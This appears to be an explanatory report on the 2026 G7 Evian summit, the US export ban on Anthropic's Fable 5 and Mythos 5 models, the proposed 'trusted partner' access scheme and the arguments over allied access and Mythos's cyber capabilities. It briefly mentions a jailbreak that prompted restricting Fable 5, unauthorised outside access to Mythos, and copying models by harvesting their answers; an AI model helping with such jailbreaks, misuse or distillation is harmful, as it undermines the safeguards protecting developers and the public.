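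The reports also left some doubt about which models the diplomats meant. Lutnick's order covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so an exemption from it would apply only to those two. But Reuters described the scheme as access to US frontier models from "AI giants like Anthropic", and the Financial Times referred to cutting-edge models in general. A scheme that broad could also have covered later models from OpenAI or Google, though in June there was no ban on those companies' models to exempt anyone from. The same Financial Times article reported that OpenAI was in the process of giving access to NATO and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Newsquawk quoted the newspaper as calling OpenAI's GPT-5.5 similarly advanced to Mythos.

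Reporters added to the confusion by using "Mythos" for both Claude Mythos Preview, the April model, and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June. Reuters wrote that the EU was seeking access to Mythos, a request that had begun with the April model. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says Anthropic offered ENISA Mythos 5, but Pisonero Hernández had reported the offer before that model came out. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) distinguishes the two models but calls Mythos 5 a public version, although Anthropic had reserved it for vetted organisations.

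The difference may not have mattered much to ENISA, since Anthropic was giving Mythos 5 to the organisations that already had the preview. It matters more for working out what the diplomats wanted. Requesting the April model meant asking to join Project Glasswing, which Anthropic ran and the White House had a say in, while requesting an exemption meant asking Lutnick to lift a legal barrier that had not existed a week earlier.

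The diplomats probably had Mythos 5 most in mind, although this is an inference and no source is reported to have said it. Reuters reported that the scheme was meant to strengthen cyber-defences, and Mythos 5 was the version without cybersecurity safeguards. A short list of partners also suits a restricted security tool better than it suits Fable 5, which Anthropic had put on general sale.

To use Mythos 5, a partner would have needed both an exemption and Anthropic's approval, which organisations had also needed before the ban. Fable 5 required no such approval, but Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone. On the evening of the dinner, even Americans, who needed no exemption, could not use them. An exemption would have been useful only if Anthropic turned a model back on and found a way to tell exempt foreigners from other foreigners. Neither the Financial Times nor Reuters was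 reported to have explained how that would work.

### What the reports left out

The early reports did not name any candidates for partner status or give criteria for choosing them. They also did not mention who would decide, what partners would have to promise in return, or when the scheme might start. On 19 June, Al Jazeera was still reporting that "few details have been disclosed".

*At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (Stargardter, 2026) reported that Macron said on Wednesday he believed there would be progress "in coming weeks". This was the nearest thing to a timetable, but he was talking about access to leading American models in general, and progress could have come by means other than the trusted partner scheme, such as an end to the ban.

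Some later articles added details that were missing from the reports of 16 June. For example, Al Majalla's commentary *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* says partners would have to agree to conditions on use and oversight that the United States found acceptable. This is a reasonable guess, because the Commerce Department seems unlikely to exempt a foreign bank without conditions, but the commentary gives no source for it.

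The executive order of 2 June does not fill the gaps either, although it also uses the term "trusted partners". Under the order, a developer could give selected partners access to a model before its general release, whereas the diplomats at Evian wanted access to models that Anthropic had already released and the government had then closed to foreigners. An organisation could in principle have qualified under one arrangement but not the other. No report from the summit connected the two.

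### Whose idea was it?

The first two reports don't establish who raised the scheme first. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick talked "about the proposal" with Europeans, which a reader could easily take to mean that he pitched it to them. Reuters reported that delegates "discussed the idea" with the Americans, which could as easily suggest that the delegates raised it. No first-hand report supports the claim that Lutnick proposed the scheme.

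The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* went further than Reuters by reporting that representatives of several member countries had "raised" the idea with Lutnick. It cited people familiar with the discussions, but otherwise follows Reuters so closely that it is probably a retelling. It also called the talks exploratory and stressed that nothing had been agreed, which fits the other evidence.

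The allies are still more likely to have come up with the scheme, because they had lost access and several were already trying to get it back. The British government spent the weekend before the summit lobbying the White House for its own exemption, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. A diplomat familiar with Macron's thinking told Bloomberg that he planned to push for European access. The European Commission had started to describe itself as a trusted partner. On the day of the lunch, *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) quoted its spokesperson for tech sovereignty, Thomas Regnier, as saying, "We are a trusted partner." Stargardter wrote that the ban had "spurred" the discussions, which also suggests that the allies were reacting to it.

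The scheme's name is weak evidence the other way, since Trump had signed an order containing the phrase "trusted partner" two weeks earlier. But diplomats who wanted a favour from Washington had good reason to use its wording, and the phrase is common enough that they may have chosen it independently.

Al Majalla gives a third version, calling the formula a summit compromise that was "neither purely French nor a ready-made US concession". A compromise would mean that both sides had accepted something, but the reports from Evian show only that they had talked.

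The most detailed account is also the least credible. Shah (2026), in *G7 Proposes AI Trusted Partner Tier*, wrote on 5 July that France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom had introduced a draft proposal for a fast-track licensing scheme, and that Lutnick's delegation had refused a binding agreement and insisted on separate deals with each country. Shah, a business consultant, gives his source only as "OECD Portal" and names no document. He attributes the ban to a "Great American AI Act", but Lutnick's letter cited the Export Control Reform Act and the export regulations. He also treats access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as still to be negotiated in July, although the Commerce Department had lifted the controls on 30 June. None of the reports from the summit mentions a formal draft or an American refusal to sign one, so there is no good reason to believe either existed.

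There is better evidence that some American officials disliked the idea of exemptions. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cites a Telegraph report in which a source familiar with the matter said Britain had "zero chance" of special treatment. Administration officials had indicated that if they rolled back the ban, they would more likely do so for the whole world. Lutnick may have disagreed with them, or he may have listened to the idea at dinner without supporting it.

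## What happened when leaders met the AI companies, and what did the summit adopt?

The leaders' official session on AI was a working lunch on Wednesday 17 June, two days after the dinner at which delegates had talked to Lutnick. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several smaller companies joined the leaders. By most accounts the lunch was mainly about common safety standards and keeping ahead of China, and the idea of trusted partners came up only indirectly. None of the nine statements the leaders adopted at Evian deals with access to American models. On frontier AI, the summit produced only a short paragraph about banks and cybersecurity, and a plan for a "platform" of democracies that Macron announced at his closing press conference.

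### The working lunch

The organisers gave the lunch the theme "Ensuring a safe, rapid and effective deployment of artificial intelligence", according to Chan. It was closed to the press and lasted more than two hours. In *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, Kirton (2026), of the University of Toronto's G7 Research Group, counted only one earlier summit at which the leaders had formally met company heads, in 2011, when Nicolas Sarkozy invited internet executives to Deauville.

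Macron said all the G7 leaders took part, along with the leaders of the partner countries, which he listed as Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke for the EU. Trump brought his Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, as well as Bessent and Lutnick. Lutnick had shut off Amodei's two best models five days earlier, and both men were at the lunch.

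Eleven companies attended, which matches Politico's count. Five were American or American-owned: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the business-software firm Salesforce. The other six G7 members had one company each: Mistral from France, Cohere from Canada, Black Forest Labs from Germany, Domyn from Italy, Sakana AI from Japan and Synthesia from the UK. Sunniva Rose (2026) reported in The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* that the hosts had invited twelve, including Sarvam AI from India.

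The six smaller companies could not have replaced what the allies had just lost. Synthesia, for example, makes software for generating videos, and Black Forest Labs is known for models that generate images. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, still saw their presence as a sign that the other members wanted AI sovereignty, meaning the ability to use and develop AI without needing another country's permission. That may be right, but the host may also have invited one company from each member simply out of courtesy.

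The ban caused little visible friction at the table. According to Axios' *New global order* (2026), Trump sat between Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Macron and Amodei sat together across from them. Two attendees told Politico that Trump talked about the ceasefire with Iran and an uncle who had been an engineer at MIT. Afterwards he called the meeting on AI "excellent" and said his administration's talks with Anthropic were "going fine". His reported comments did not mention the allies' access.

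### What did governments pitch to the companies?

The National makes the strongest claim that governments raised the trusted-partner idea with the companies. According to the headline of Sunniva Rose's report, the G7 pitched a "trusted partnership" to the AI chiefs in the hope of sharing frontier models. Europeans were lobbying to count as a trusted partner, and her diplomatic sources spoke of partners exchanging innovations.

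An exchange implies that the Europeans would have given something in return, whereas the exemption Reuters had described the day before would only have restored allies' use of American models. It is not clear what the Europeans had in mind, though the presence of Mistral and the other smaller companies would fit with an exchange.

A government that wanted Mythos 5 had good reason to pitch such a scheme to Anthropic as well as to the US administration. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could exempt anyone from Lutnick's order, but Anthropic still had to approve every organisation that used the model. Amodei was also negotiating with the administration that week and could have argued for foreign customers.

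The pitch was probably not made to everyone at the lunch. Arthur Mensch of Mistral told Politico that nobody had addressed the suspension directly and that the subject came up through the interdependence of supply chains. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the group discussed how to keep AI available to people around the world, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). Von der Leyen came closest to a direct request. She said at the lunch that it was in the interest of both the US and the EU for Europeans to use the best models, as Stargardter reported, but she also praised Washington's efforts to make AI firms release powerful models responsibly.

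Leaders probably had a better chance to make specific requests in private meetings. Bloomberg reported that Macron had discussed options with Amodei and planned to see executives from Meta and OpenAI separately. Altman also met many of the heads of state individually, and according to Axios, they repeatedly told him that they wanted AI companies to be dependable partners. They were concerned about how far they could trust an American supplier, whereas the scheme that diplomats had discussed with Lutnick would have Washington decide which foreigners it trusted.

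### A US-led coalition

Amodei and Hassabis both proposed an American-led coalition of countries that would shape rules and standards for AI and protect its members against the technology's risks. Nicol-Schwarz (2026) reported this for CNBC on the day of the lunch, citing two people who knew about the discussions and were not authorised to talk about them. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, agreed that the United States could lead the coalition, according to one of those two people and a third person.

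Hassabis's part in this is well established, because Axios later confirmed some of his words. He asked for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would ideally work closely with other democracies. Axios also confirmed a vaguer remark from Amodei, who told the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter", meaning that democracies should stay together against authoritarian governments. The details of Amodei's proposal come from only one of CNBC's anonymous sources, and Anthropic declined to comment.

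According to that source, Amodei wanted countries to cooperate on "structured access" to frontier models and on trade in chips and critical components that would exclude China. He also wanted them to work together on intelligence and against the use of AI in cyberattacks and bioterrorism. In AI policy, structured access means letting people use a model under the developer's control, as in Project Glasswing or OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders.

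Amodei's proposal was the closest of the companies' proposals to the trusted-partner scheme. Both would let some foreigners use a powerful model and keep others out. But the diplomats wanted an exception to one American order, which Lutnick could have granted the same week. Amodei was describing a lasting arrangement between countries that covered chips as well as models, which would have taken much longer to negotiate. It is unclear who would have chosen the users. Quartz (2026) described his idea as "a shared framework for controlling access", which suggests that the countries would decide together. CNBC's source did not describe shared control, so this may just be Quartz's paraphrase.

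Hassabis's standards body could have specified how developers should test a model before release, and perhaps what a model must not do, but it would not have given a French bank, for example, access to Mythos 5.

Later accounts made the coalition sound more settled than it was. The headline of Constantin's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026) added that Canada "said yes", although Carney had agreed only that Washington could lead such a group. Her article also says that the lunch produced no binding commitments. A month later, Bitter wrote of a reported US-led coalition "through a 'trusted partner' program". This combines two proposals that the original reports treated separately and that no source from the summit connects. Company heads made one over lunch, and diplomats had discussed the other with Lutnick on Monday.

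### OpenAI's testing forum

In remarks OpenAI gave to reporters, Altman called for an international forum that "establishes globally accepted standards for testing", provides impartial analysis of what models can do and how dangerous they are, and gives countries a place to cooperate. He also told the leaders that governments should set the rules: "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine."

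This sounds generous towards governments, but it leaves open which one a company should obey when two disagree. Altman also addressed that at the lunch, saying OpenAI "will be governed by the laws of the United States", though it appreciated the sovereignty of the other democracies in the room. So if Lutnick had sent his letter to OpenAI, the company would presumably have cut off the same allies.

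A testing forum would assess whether a model is safe enough to release, while an access scheme would assess the customer. Lehane thought that the first could lead to the second, and described common standards to reporters as a "pathway" towards keeping access to frontier models. He probably meant that if governments had agreed on what counts as adequate testing, Washington would have less reason to withdraw a model that had passed.

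Officials said they had restricted Fable 5 because of a jailbreak. An agreed test might have settled whether the jailbreak was serious enough to justify a recall. It would have helped less with Mythos 5, where the question was which organisations should have access, which testing the model could not settle.

Lehane also said that countries and companies were "coalescing" around such a forum, and that leaders from outside the United States accepted that Washington could take the lead. He was not a neutral witness, because his chief executive had proposed the forum. Others who were there partly agreed with him. Victor Riparbelli of Synthesia told Politico that standards were probably "the most realistic to agree on". Aidan Gomez of Cohere told the Associated Press that the group had discussed several proposals, and summed up the consensus as "we need something", which suggests less agreement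 than Lehane described.

Mensch disliked this direction. He told Politico that a company or country could make itself unassailable abroad by "owning the standards and enforcing them", and that American firms tend to ask others to trust them while they set standards at home and export them. His worry is reasonable, though his company competes with the American ones and he has an interest in raising it. If access depends on meeting a standard that Washington controls, the allies still depend on Washington, just at an earlier stage.

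### Cohere's sovereign alternative

Gomez wanted the allies to depend less on American permission. Before the lunch, he said that Cohere, which had bought the German company Aleph Alpha earlier in the year, hoped to extend its "sovereign AI" partnerships from Canada and Germany to every G7 country. Customers would own their models and data and have the computers nearby. At the lunch, he argued that the G7 should produce both the most capable AI in the world and the second most capable. The Associated Press, in a report carried by WOKV, interpreted this as a reference to the United States and China being the only two major AI powers.

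Under an access scheme, a German ministry would use the best American model for as long as Washington allowed it, while Cohere's plan would give it a weaker model that nobody could shut off remotely on Washington's orders. The weaker model may well be good enough for drafting documents or answering questions from the public, but it is a poor substitute when the ministry needs to find software flaws before an attacker with a stronger model does. Allies wanted Mythos mainly for this purpose.

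A country can seek alternatives to the big AI companies and still accept a coalition led by the United States. Earlier in June, Canada had announced a plan to help middle powers develop such an alternative, and Carney told reporters on his way to the summit that the ban showed a need to "build out and diversify". A few days later he agreed that the United States could lead a coalition.

### The nine statements

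At his closing press conference Macron listed the nine statements that the leaders had adopted unanimously. They cover:

- geopolitical issues, including Ukraine and the Middle East
- the fight against cancer
- the Ebola outbreak
- international partnerships, mostly about financing for developing countries
- supply chains for critical materials
- balanced economic growth
- migrant smuggling
- drug trafficking
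- the safety of minors online

The summit's statements on growth and on minors mention AI. Bitter noted that digital matters made up 47 per cent of the leaders' commitments at the 2025 Kananaskis summit and a smaller share at Evian. The wars and the economy took up much of the agenda, and negotiators usually settle most of a summit's texts well in advance. The ban came three days before the leaders arrived, which left little time to agree on a text about it, even if Washington had been willing.

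The G7 leaders' statement on growth has one paragraph on frontier models, containing three requests. First, the leaders asked their finance ministers and central bank governors "to further discuss emerging opportunities and potential risks" from AI, including in finance, and to consider its effects on productivity and jobs. They are to do this with financial supervisors, global financial institutions and technology companies.

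The leaders then asked the G7 cyber expert group to share more information and identify best practices, "as appropriate" and "in light of the recent developments regarding frontier artificial intelligence models". The group advises the finance ministers and central bank governors on the security of the financial system. The leaders also encouraged more dialogue between cybersecurity agencies and the relevant institutions in existing G7 groups.

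The paragraph doesn't commit anyone to much. It sets no deadline, creates no new body, and doesn't name Mythos, Anthropic or the ban. "Recent developments" most likely means Mythos and models like it, but a reader could take it to include the ban, and the drafters may have been happy to leave that open. Stargardter wrote that the leaders would have officials assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, which is a little stronger than asking them to discuss it.

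Information sharing could still be of some use to a bank without Mythos. If an American bank uses the model to find a flaw in software that European banks also run, a warning through the cyber expert group would let the European banks fix it. But they would depend on what others chose to look for, and would not learn about flaws in any of their own systems that no outsider had examined.

The drafters were very unlikely to have had American AI in mind in two other passages of the statement that could look relevant out of context. One calls on all countries "to avoid arbitrary export restrictions", which is roughly what the allies might have said about Lutnick's order, but it comes in a paragraph about energy, fertiliser and the Strait of Hormuz. The other promises to reduce "excessive dependencies" in strategic sectors, including critical technologies. It follows complaints about non-market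 policies and excess industrial capacity, and Macron had complained of overcapacity and excessive subsidies in China.

### The commitment to common standards

Bitter's evaluation for the G7 Research Group gives a more impressive account of what the leaders adopted, saying they all agreed to data sharing and to "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models and algorithms. Read on its own, this sounds like the testing forum Altman had asked for.

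The words come from the G7 leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors. Bitter's quotation leaves out the purpose given later in the same sentence, "to objectively evaluate impact on minors' safety". The leaders were writing about research into how AI and other digital services affect people under 18. That would cover an evaluation of whether a chatbot encourages children to harm themselves, but not a test of how well Mythos can break into a bank.

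The sentence also says only that scientific knowledge and policymaking benefit from shared data, evaluations and standards, which is weaker than a promise. Two sentences later, the leaders promise to work with "relevant stakeholders" to support this research. They asked their ministers to assess progress by the end of 2026.

The call is fairly detailed on child safety. The leaders wanted AI chatbots to have safe default settings for children, parental controls and age checks. They also supported industry efforts to help children tell real images and text from synthetic ones, and said they were committed to prohibiting the use of AI to generate child sexual abuse material. All five partner countries supported the call, but only Egypt, Kenya and South Korea supported the statement on growth.

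G7 members have a good record of keeping promises like these. Kirton put average compliance with the AI, quantum and digital commitments from Kananaskis at 91 per cent, and American compliance at 84 per cent. But promises to hold discussions or support research are easy to keep, so these figures are weak evidence of whether Washington would have honoured a promise to give its allies access.

### Macron's platform

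The summit's main result on frontier models was therefore an announcement by Macron. He said that over the coming months the countries would build "a platform for discussion and cooperation between a number of democracies" facing the risks of AI. They would use it to set common standards and share what they knew about AI's effects on security, along with possible solutions. Their ministers would meet in September to finalise the work, and several leaders would also get together.

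Macron called this "exactly what we have agreed upon". Accounts from Politico and OpenAI partly support him, as people at the lunch broadly favoured working together on standards. But no text defines the platform, and it was not clear which democracies would belong to it. He presented it as a step beyond the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an initiative backed by France and Canada and hosted by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. The G7 had also supported a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, under Japan's presidency. The allies therefore already had voluntary rules and places to discuss AI, but neither had protected them from the ban.

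Participants also seem to have left with different ideas of who would be in charge. Hassabis and Lehane expected the United States to lead, while von der Leyen spoke of a shared European and American responsibility. Macron named no leader in his announcement. American support for any of this was a change for the Trump administration, which had long argued for leaving AI developers alone.

The platform could have helped the allies' case for access without granting it. Macron said better rules were needed to keep frontier models away from authoritarian regimes and people who might threaten cybersecurity, but that "the answer cannot be a lack of cooperation between democracies". If the members agreed on how to keep a model secure, Washington might worry less about a French or Japanese customer leaking it to China. But Macron did not promise that members would get to use one another's models.

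He was more direct when reporters asked about the ban. He said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised how dangerous these models could be. But he also called the decision "a bad thing" and "in some regards strictly nationalist", according to Arab News' *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI*. According to Stargardter, he argued that wider access to Mythos was in Washington's interest, since nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment. He added that France would put more money into its own AI industry in case cooperation failed.

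In one of his answers, he said "our relevant agencies must first cooperate" so that the governments would have a smooth relationship on security and cybersecurity. He may have expected the French and American security services to agree on terms before French companies got the models back. That would have been slower than an exemption from Lutnick, and officials who were not at the lunch would have handled the negotiations.

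## What were the arguments for and against giving allies access?

At Evian, allied leaders argued that restoring their access would also benefit the United States, because European and American banks are closely tied and American AI companies need foreign customers. US officials replied that exempting anyone would defeat the purpose of the restrictions. The allies also had reasons to be wary of a trusted-partner scheme, since members would still need American permission and countries left out would fall behind their neighbours.

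### Protecting banks and infrastructure

Von der Leyen argued for access on defence grounds at the leaders' lunch. "We use each other's trusted technology, and our financial systems are interconnected," she said, according to Payne and Brice of Reuters. She concluded that both sides would gain if Europeans could safely use the best models.

She left out most of the steps in this argument, but they can be filled in. Other developers will eventually have models that hack as well as Mythos does, and some of those models will reach criminals or hostile states. If a bank gets such a model before attackers do, it can find and fix weaknesses in its own systems, making a break-in less likely. European and American banks lend to each other and settle payments together every day, so a serious failure in Frankfurt could cause losses in New York.

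Other governments applied this reasoning beyond banks. France wanted Mythos to help protect energy, water, communications and health networks, according to Al Majalla. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, said the ban had direct implications for defence because the most capable models are now used in drones and counter-drone systems as well as cybersecurity, The Next Web reported. Narayan may be right, but his argument probably didn't help the British request, because Washington has more reason to be careful with a military tool than with one that repairs bank software.

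Rose and colleagues reported that the European Union also wanted to study what Mythos could do. This is a much smaller request, since only a few government testers would need access. The London policy institute Chatham House supported it after the ban ended, in *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). It argued that regulators need to know what models can do, and that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence governments would rely on in a shared emergency, such as a financial crash. This argument holds even if Mythos is of little use to banks.

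### How much did Mythos help defenders?

If weaker models could find the same flaws, the allies had lost less than they feared. The day before the ban, the research group Epoch AI published a review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review separated two skills that an attacker needs and that Anthropic had advertised together. Finding a vulnerability means spotting a weakness in a program, such as a line of code that lets the program write data into the wrong part of memory. Exploiting the vulnerability means working out exactly what to send the program so that it crashes or runs the attacker's commands.

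Claude Mythos Preview was clearly better at exploiting flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measured this skill, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (with a margin of error from 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Mythos Preview also succeeded in three out of ten attempts at one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks, in which no other model had succeeded.

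The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had also given Glasswing members free credits to search for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with as much searching.

The case of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, supports this doubt. Its maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools. Mythos reported five problems, but only one was a real vulnerability, and it was not serious. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better than the earlier tools at finding problems. Curl is a hard test, though, because few programs have been checked as much.

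Glasswing members were more enthusiastic. On 22 May, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and thought Mythos raised fewer false alarms than human testers. One bank used Mythos to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

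Most of these figures come from Anthropic or its partners, and they don't show what another model would have found with the same effort. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's main advantages for defenders were that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered. It can check whether a suspected flaw is real by writing a working attack, which could save a bank's security staff a lot of time.

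In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, security specialist Bruce Schneier called it "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He complained that Anthropic wouldn't release the details that would let outsiders check the claim, and pointed out that almost nobody had patched the flaws.

Anthropic's figures for open-source software support his last point. By late May the company had reported 530 serious bugs to the people who maintain the affected programs, and they had fixed 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

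Progress was still slow nearly five months into the project. Writing for the security firm VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings, but the ledger listed only 2,736 of them and marked 202 as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes, a mismatch Garrity couldn't explain. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as serious, while maintainers rated 51.3 per cent as serious.

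These numbers cover open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. A company can repair its own code faster if it has the money. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors and spent more than $100 million to patch flaws that Mythos had found, according to *Bank of America had to hire 1,000 contractors to patch software flaws* (Fadilpašić, 2026). By October, Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026). So the model gave well-funded defenders many flaws to fix, though a small European bank might have struggled to fix the flaws it found.

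Many European banks had plenty of known problems to work on without Mythos. In its latest annual review, the European Central Bank found deficiencies at 92 per cent of lenders, and nearly three-quarters got poor scores (Walker, 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*). This suggests that the banks needed better protection, but not necessarily a better way of finding flaws.

The ban also left foreigners with access to Anthropic's weaker public models. Companies had used one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic said such models could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones.

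European banks also benefit when their suppliers use Mythos. If Microsoft finds a flaw in Windows, its patch protects a bank in Milan as well as one in Chicago. FIS, which sells software to banks, moved to monthly security patches as Mythos exposed hidden flaws (Wong, 2026, *FIS rolls out monthly security patches as Mythos exposes hidden flaws*). The allies' case for direct access is therefore strongest for software that only they can examine, such as a bank's own payment system or the controls of a national power grid.

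The evidence supports von der Leyen's conclusion, but less strongly than the talk of Mythos before the summit suggested. Mythos's clearest advance was in attacking, which gave the allies good reason to hurry their repairs and Washington good reason to be careful about who used the model.

### Would anyone buy AI that Washington can shut off?

Macron argued on commercial grounds that the ban would drive customers away from American companies. He warned that firms could lose value if they switched access off like a light switch, according to an Associated Press report carried by SecurityWeek. A foreign company that builds a product on an American model pays for software, training and testing that it may not be able to reuse with another model. If Washington can end the service overnight, the company will want a lower price or a second supplier, or it will go elsewhere from the start.

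This argument was awkward for the Trump administration because its own policy depended on foreign customers. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for ensuring that "our allies are building on American technology", as Bertuzzi noted. That month Trump also ordered an export programme to sell allies complete systems of American chips, models and software. The programme offered chosen companies faster reviews of their export licences and help from US officials abroad.

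Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who had wanted this policy to work. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration AI adviser, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the ban showed the thinking behind the programme was "no longer relevant to decision makers" in the government. An unnamed tech industry source added that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI.

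Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argued that the ban repeated an earlier mistake by treating allies as adversaries. He was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about American surveillance. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) recalls that President Obama tried to calm Americans by saying the surveillance did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. European customers started looking for local suppliers, and Europe's highest court later struck down two agreements on transferring data to the United States.

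The Snowden parallel can also support the other side. Stargardter noted that thirteen years after the leaks, American companies still dominate cloud computing, chip design and advanced AI. European customers complained but mostly kept buying, because the alternatives were worse. Macron was pleading for access to Mythos while he warned that nobody would buy it. But the leaks didn't interrupt anyone's service, whereas the ban cut customers off within hours. Purchasing managers may take a loss of service more seriously than a worry about privacy.

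The White House defended the ban to Axios as part of an effort to "balance" innovation and national security. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, thought it could still be a "one-off". If so, most of the commercial damage would fade, but he also thought companies would now have to plan for losing part of their technology at short notice.

But Macron's argument doesn't quite support a trusted-partner scheme. A French company with an exemption could use Mythos again, but Washington could withdraw the exemption as suddenly as it had imposed the ban. A company in a country without an exemption would have even less reason to buy American. If the trouble is that customers can't predict what Washington will do, they need rules on when it may cut off a model and how much notice it must give. Kerry reached a similar conclusion and called on Congress to pass a law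 setting up a regular process for reviewing advanced models.

### The case for keeping foreigners out

Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, asked for an exemption for British citizens and companies. A Trump administration official called exempting another country "completely illogical", according to a New York Post report cited in Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026). "It's America making sure the technology is protected," the official said.

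That would be a fair reply if the aim was to deny the models to all foreigners, but the reason Lutnick gave in his letter was narrower: the models could be diverted to hostile military intelligence services. The letter also required licences, which let a government approve the exports it considers safe. Approving a British hospital was therefore consistent with Lutnick's reasoning.

A better argument for restriction is that every organisation that joins brings more employees, contractors and passwords, and an intruder needs to compromise only one. Washington also has less power over customers abroad. It can't easily inspect a bank in Rome, question its staff or prosecute an employee who sells a login. Mythos is so good at exploiting software flaws that even a short period of misuse could do serious harm before Anthropic noticed.

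Adding customers does not, however, make the model itself much easier to steal, since customers never receive the weights. The added danger is that someone will misuse an account or collect enough answers to train a rival model. The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, criticised the ban but took this worry seriously. In *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), it interpreted the order as a way to stop Chinese developers from copying the models, and judged that Chinese laboratories had "almost certainly" used this method to catch up before.

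There was little public evidence for the suspicion that a China-linked group had already used Mythos. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited only one person familiar with the matter. It was unclear which group it was, how it had got access, or how the White House had found out. Without those details, nobody outside the government can tell whether barring foreigners would have kept the group out.

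Nationality is a poor measure of these risks. Under the order, a Chinese citizen with a green card could have kept using Mythos at an American company, while the head of security at a British bank could not. A data breach like the one that helped outsiders get access to Mythos in April could happen to an American customer as easily as to a foreign one.

Nationality partly indicates which government has legal control over a user. American courts can more easily enforce the law against people and companies in the United States, and a hostile government may be able to pressure its own citizens abroad. These are reasons to look closely at some users, but they hardly justify treating Canadians the same way as Russians.

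An exemption by country would have a similar weakness. If France became a trusted partner, a badly protected French firm might get access along with a well-protected one. The European Central Bank's findings suggest that this is a real concern, since attackers could steal a login from a bank with weak security. It would be more sensible to judge each organisation by its security, its reasons for wanting the model and how closely Anthropic can monitor its use.

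That kind of screening was possible. Officials had approved a list of organisations for Mythos in the spring and later objected to one South Korean company on it, without claiming that all South Koreans were a risk. In October Anthropic replaced its invitations with three levels of access that security teams can apply for. But vetting takes time, and officials who thought they had found an urgent danger may have wanted to stop access first and vet users later. That makes the ban easier to defend as a pause of a few days than as a lasting policy.

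Opponents also doubted that a ban could keep such abilities from spreading. Chatham House argued that restrictions on valuable technology don't fully stop its spread, and that blocking a release doesn't slow the development of more powerful models. According to The Next Web, cybersecurity leaders told Lutnick in their 14 June open letter that Anthropic's models were only a small advance over rivals such as China's Kimi 2.7, which anyone could use.

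The letter weakens its own argument, though. DW, which counted more than 170 signatories, reported that they also accused the government of depriving defenders of their strongest tools, but defenders had not lost much if Mythos was only slightly better than a free Chinese model. Epoch AI's results suggest that the lead was substantial, which would make the loss more serious but also strengthen the case for keeping Mythos away from attackers.

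A delay can be useful even if the technology spreads in the end, and Anthropic had started Glasswing for this reason. The delay helps allies if they can use it to prepare. European banks, for example, could use Mythos to search their systems for flaws in the months before attackers have similar models. If the ban keeps Mythos from the banks too, they have to rely on weaker tools and other people's patches during that time.

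The US government may also have withheld Mythos from allies to protect its own spying. Chatham House noted reports that Anthropic engineers were helping the National Security Agency use the model in operations against adversaries. If an ally found and repaired a flaw in common software, US intelligence agencies could no longer exploit it. But no official is reported to have given this as a reason for the ban, and Glasswing's American members were already repairing thousands of such flaws.

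### Is permission from Washington worth having?

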